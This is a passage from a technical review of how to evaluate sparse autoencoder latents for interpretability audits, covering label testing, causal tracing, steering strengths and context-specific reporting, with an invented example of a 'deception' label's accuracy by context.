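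Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, labels as web development instructions. New texts written from that label didn't activate the latent, because it responds to one programming language, Dart. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs but activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

Testing a label on more of the same data won't reveal such errors. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the study's labels were nearly perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

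A practical test is to write new texts that fit the label, in the contexts the audit covers, along with near misses that the label excludes. The tester should count latents that fail to fire separately from false alarms. The result also needs a baseline. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found in experiments on images that even an untrained SAE matched labelled concepts better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 entries.

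### Scoring the latents that matter most

A dictionary's average label score can hide failures in the latents that do most of the work. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what a dictionary is for, which in their view is to supply the basic units of an explanation. They derive five criteria:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Every latent represents only one concept.
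- No latent is unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

To find the latents that matter most, they calculate each one's share of the total activity on an input *x*, which they call its dominance:

dominanceᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

They average this over many inputs and sort the latents into quarters. A language model then receives a latent's label and three texts, on which the latent has low, medium and high activity, and has to rank the texts by activity. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Ranking is harder than predicting whether a latent is active, and it exposes faulty labels that a yes/no test would pass. In a trial with 80 artificial latents, the correct label scored higher on the ranking test than one that swapped medium and high activity for all 80, but for at most 22 on yes/no tests.

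Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 600 SAEs. Labels for the most dominant quarter put three texts in the right order 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. That gap is small and didn't appear in every SAE design. It matters more to an auditor that both groups of labels failed more than a third of the time.

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents were more likely to have near-duplicates, some of which had similar effects on the output but were active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. When they added each latent's direction to texts where neither was active, both directions made the same test word more likely, and the overall changes in the output had a cosine of 0.943.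 They call this feature sharding. A concept such as colour could be split in the same way, with different latents representing it in different kinds of sentence. An auditor who watched only one of those latents would miss the concept in the other kinds.

The five criteria cover only part of what an audit needs. A latent can meet all five even if another training run doesn't find it, and Zhang and Wang say that meeting them isn't enough to show what a latent causes.

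### What a latent is connected to

A different kind of unit is defined by what it does inside the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work this out from the weights, without any sample texts. A latent's encoder weights read from the activation, and its direction writes to it. Liu and Deng compare these with other parts of the model in four ways:

| Part of the latent | Compared with | What the result shows |
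|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Vectors for input tokens | Which words switch the latent on |
| Direction | Vectors for output tokens | Which words it makes more likely |
| Direction | Query grids in the next layer | Whether it changes what a token looks for |
| Direction | Key grids in the next layer | Whether it makes a token attract more attention |

Liu and Deng classed a latent as semantic if it promoted a small set of words that were spelled alike and that the model represented as similar in meaning. On average, 24 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. The exact shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the low figures suggest that not every latent has a topic. Some of the other latents steer attention, which labels based on example texts can easily miss.

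To check these predictions, they set a latent's strength to zero and compared the effect with that of removing a similar latent that hadn't passed the test. Removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top word more than removing the other latent did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The success rate was also 88 to 100 per cent for latents predicted to steer attention.

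The best argument for this approach is that weights don't change during a conversation, so neither does the description. A latent's effect can still change with context, because later layers respond to the whole activation. Liu and Deng removed each latent only from the text that activates it most, so their results show that it has the predicted effect there but don't establish that it has the same effect in other text.

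### Grammatical number as a test case

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compare contexts in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. In their view, a latent gets its meaning from its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. They trace one such chain, which makes a model continue "The man in the park" with "is" and "The men in the park" with "are".

They first looked for latents whose strengths differ between singular and plural sentences. Their measure, Cliff's delta, compares random pairs:

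δ = P(strength is higher in the singular) − P(strength is higher in the plural)

A value of 1 or −1 means that the two groups don't overlap, and they kept latents beyond 0.7 in either direction. They then gave the latent in a plural sentence the strength it has in the matching singular one, and measured the model's preference for singular verbs across 367 pairs such as "is" and "are":

effect = (preference after the swap − plural preference) / (singular preference − plural preference)

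If the preference is 2 for the singular sentence and −1 for the plural one, the difference is 3. If the swap then moves the plural sentence from −1 to 0.5, a change of 1.5, the effect is 1.5/3, or 0.5, which means the latent accounts for half of the difference.

Most of the work used Pythia-70M, a very small model, but Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated part of it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each of the larger models, one latent for plural nouns had the main effect in all three types of sentence:

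| Sentence type | Gemma, plural to singular | Gemma, singular to plural | Llama, plural to singular | Llama, singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The men in the park …" | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "The men that the dog sees …" | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| "The man that the dogs …" | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The direction of the effect is stable, but its size more than doubles between some types of sentence. The models also had almost no matching latents for singular nouns. They seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, so an auditor who found no "singular" latent would be wrong to conclude that the model does not track grammatical number.

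Two latents in Pythia-70M show why the context matters. When Solinsky and Pakhomov strengthened one of them, plural verbs became more likely, so a label based on steering alone would have been "use a plural verb". But in sentences like "The men that the dog sees", that latent's normal strength depended on the wrong noun, "dog", and the model didn't use it to choose the main verb. The other latent did help choose the verb, but only when other words came between the subject and the verb.

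Other teams can also find a unit again by its causal role. The plural latents in the three models are different vectors, but the same procedure finds them. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar in networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different directions, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but when the networks themselves were retrained, causal effects were concentrated in a few latents to a similar degree.

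The drawback is that the method needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the property of interest. English has such pairs for grammatical number, but nobody has an equally clean set for deception, because changing a true statement into a lie usually also changes the facts, the speaker's aims or the wording.

### Effects that vary on purpose

Even a latent with a constant role can affect the output differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents, each in many contexts, in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. If a latent had a single effect, these changes would all point in the same direction, but such latents were rare in all three types of SAE they tested.

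The changes more often stayed within a few directions for latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, and were mostly scattered for latents linked to copying a word or following a rule given in the prompt. Scattered changes aren't necessarily a fault, because a latent that helps copy a word should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "find" in another. Its effect has to be described as an operation, such as "repeat what came next last time", rather than as a list of words.

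The statement must also specify the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in a small Qwen model. The texts that activated it most contained the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the latent removed all the disclaimers. At half that strength, the model replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. In a Gemma model, a similar latent produced a cleaner switch, to a voice that spoke as "we".

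They also suppressed three latents that each seemed to control the same philosophical style. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength filled those texts with placeholder words. Testing the latents one at a time would have missed their shared role. A practical test of a causal unit should therefore swap or remove it in several contexts and at several strengths, both alone and with related latents. It should also compare each result with that of a similar intervention on an unrelated latent.

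### Neighbours and free text

A latent's position among its neighbours might survive retraining better than the latent itself. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that change from seed to seed still lie in small, recurring regions of the activation space, so another team may find the same group of latents without finding the same members. Neighbours also give some information about a latent's effects. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the crowding of directions around a latent partly predicts how much steering it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, though, it predicted only whether a latent could be steered at all.

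But a latent has the same neighbours in every conversation, so a list of them can't show that its meaning has changed. It is also unclear how well neighbours can identify a unit across models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) leaves open whether two networks that store the same features in superposition would pass tests based on neighbours. A fair test would label a group of latents in one SAE, find the corresponding group in another, and check whether the label predicts the second group's activity in contexts not used to match the groups.

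Free-text descriptions, such as those from natural language autoencoders, need no fixed reading, but a description can pass the reconstruction check and still contain false claims. Two runs may also describe the same activation in different words, so there is no obvious unit to look for across runs. Researchers could test the descriptions by introducing one known difference between two otherwise identical conversations and counting how often the descriptions mention it, with a separate count for each context.

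Free text can also improve ordinary labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) produces a label directly from a latent's direction. For a latent that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it generated "forever". This label matches the word that activates the latent and is much easier to test.

### A rule or a declared range

When a reading changes with context, a label can include the rule for the change, as Kaplan's "character" does for "I". "What the current role treats as true" is one such rule. A rule like this covers contexts nobody has tested, but it may have exceptions. To test it, researchers should write it down first and then use it to predict readings in new contexts, especially those where the rule and a plain label predict different readings.

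Without such a rule, an accurate label needs a stated range, such as "deception, in English chats of up to ten turns, without role-play". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. It treats a concept as a set of inputs and distinguishes three levels of success. A latent *detects* a concept if it is active on every example of it. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the match extends, with little error, to the whole space of possible activations.

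A latent can separate a concept perfectly in the available data and still be active across large regions of activation space that contain no data. If a new kind of conversation produces activations in those regions, the latent will be active even though nothing in the old data connects them to the concept, and no test on that data could have revealed the problem. Users can see where the evidence ends from the range of activations on which the latent was tested.

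A range is useful only if people can tell when a conversation has left it. Some signs take little compute to detect, such as latents close to the TopK cutoff, or pairs of latents that Dorrell's theory rules out but that appeared together on unfamiliar text. Neither sign catches every failure. The best way to test a range is to hold out whole contexts, rather than a random sample of texts, and check whether the signs appear where the label fails.

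The candidates compare as follows:

| Unit | Can others find it again? | Does the label predict activity? | Is the effect known? | Can people notice failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent with a label | Often, if it is common | On texts like those behind the label | No | Seldom |
| Latent with a label and a range | Often, if it is common | In the tested contexts | In the tested contexts and strengths | Yes, if they can recognise the range |
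| Rule from context to reading | Only if the rule fits a new dictionary | Yes, if the rule holds | Only if the rule covers effects | When a prediction fails |
| Connections or causal role | Yes, by repeating the procedure | Needs a separate test | Yes, where someone has intervened | Yes, with matched comparisons |
| Position among neighbours | Perhaps as a group | Little evidence | Partly | Seldom |
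| Free-text description | No fixed unit | Describes one activation at a time | By editing the text | Partly, through reconstruction |

For audits today, the most practical unit is a latent with a label and a declared range, as long as causal tests support any claim about effects. It commits researchers to the smallest claim, and they can widen the range or replace it with a rule as they gather evidence.

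### What a report by context would look like

An invented example shows the difference a range makes. Suppose a tester checks a "deception" label on 2,000 texts, half of which contain deception. The label is right when the latent is active on a deceptive text or inactive on an honest one. It is right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary text and 40 per cent of the time in long role-play, which makes up 5 per cent of the test set. The average is

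0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 40 = 92.25 per cent

A published score of 92 per cent would look excellent. A report by context would look like this:

| Context | Texts | Label right | Margin of error | Active on deceptive texts | Inactive on honest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1,900 | 95% | ±1 point | 94% | 96% |
| Long role-play | 100 | 40% | ±10 points | 20% | 60% |
| Long coding sessions | 0 | Unknown | – | Unknown | Unknown |

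In role-play, the latent misses four out of five deceptive texts and is active more often on honest ones, so it is less accurate than a coin toss. The average also depends on the mix of texts. If half of the conversations in an audit were long role-plays, the same label would be right only 67.5 per cent of the time. The row for coding sessions is empty, so there is no basis for assuming that the label works there.

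Such a report costs more because every context needs its own sample. For a label that is right a share *p* of the time on *n* independent texts, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires up to 385 texts per context. If 5 per cent of texts are role-play, a random sample would need 7,700 texts to include that many role-plays, so collecting or writing them deliberately takes much less work.

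One pass of the SAE over the conversations gives the strengths of every latent, but judging whether each conversation fits a label takes longer. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need about 32 hours to check one label against 385 long role-plays. Checking the labels for all 65,536 latents in a dictionary would take about 2.1 million hours. An audit that relies on 20 labels would take about 640 hours of human time, or 64 if a language model judged the conversations and people checked a tenth of them.

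Testing effects adds more computation. Removing the latent and a comparison latent at three strengths each, plus one run without changes, takes seven runs per conversation, or 2,695 for each context. Existing surveys limit the computation by using short texts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), which studies how stable the effects of steering are across contexts, used 2,048 contexts for each of its four models, but each context was only 48 tokens long, too short to contain a role-play that develops over several turns.

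Contexts also combine. If testers distinguish long from short conversations, role-play from ordinary chat, English from other languages, and tool use from plain text, they have 16 contexts and need 6,160 texts for each label. Ten such distinctions would produce 1,024 contexts, too many to test one by one. If a rule predicted how each distinction changes the reading, testers could test the distinctions separately and check only a sample of the combinations.
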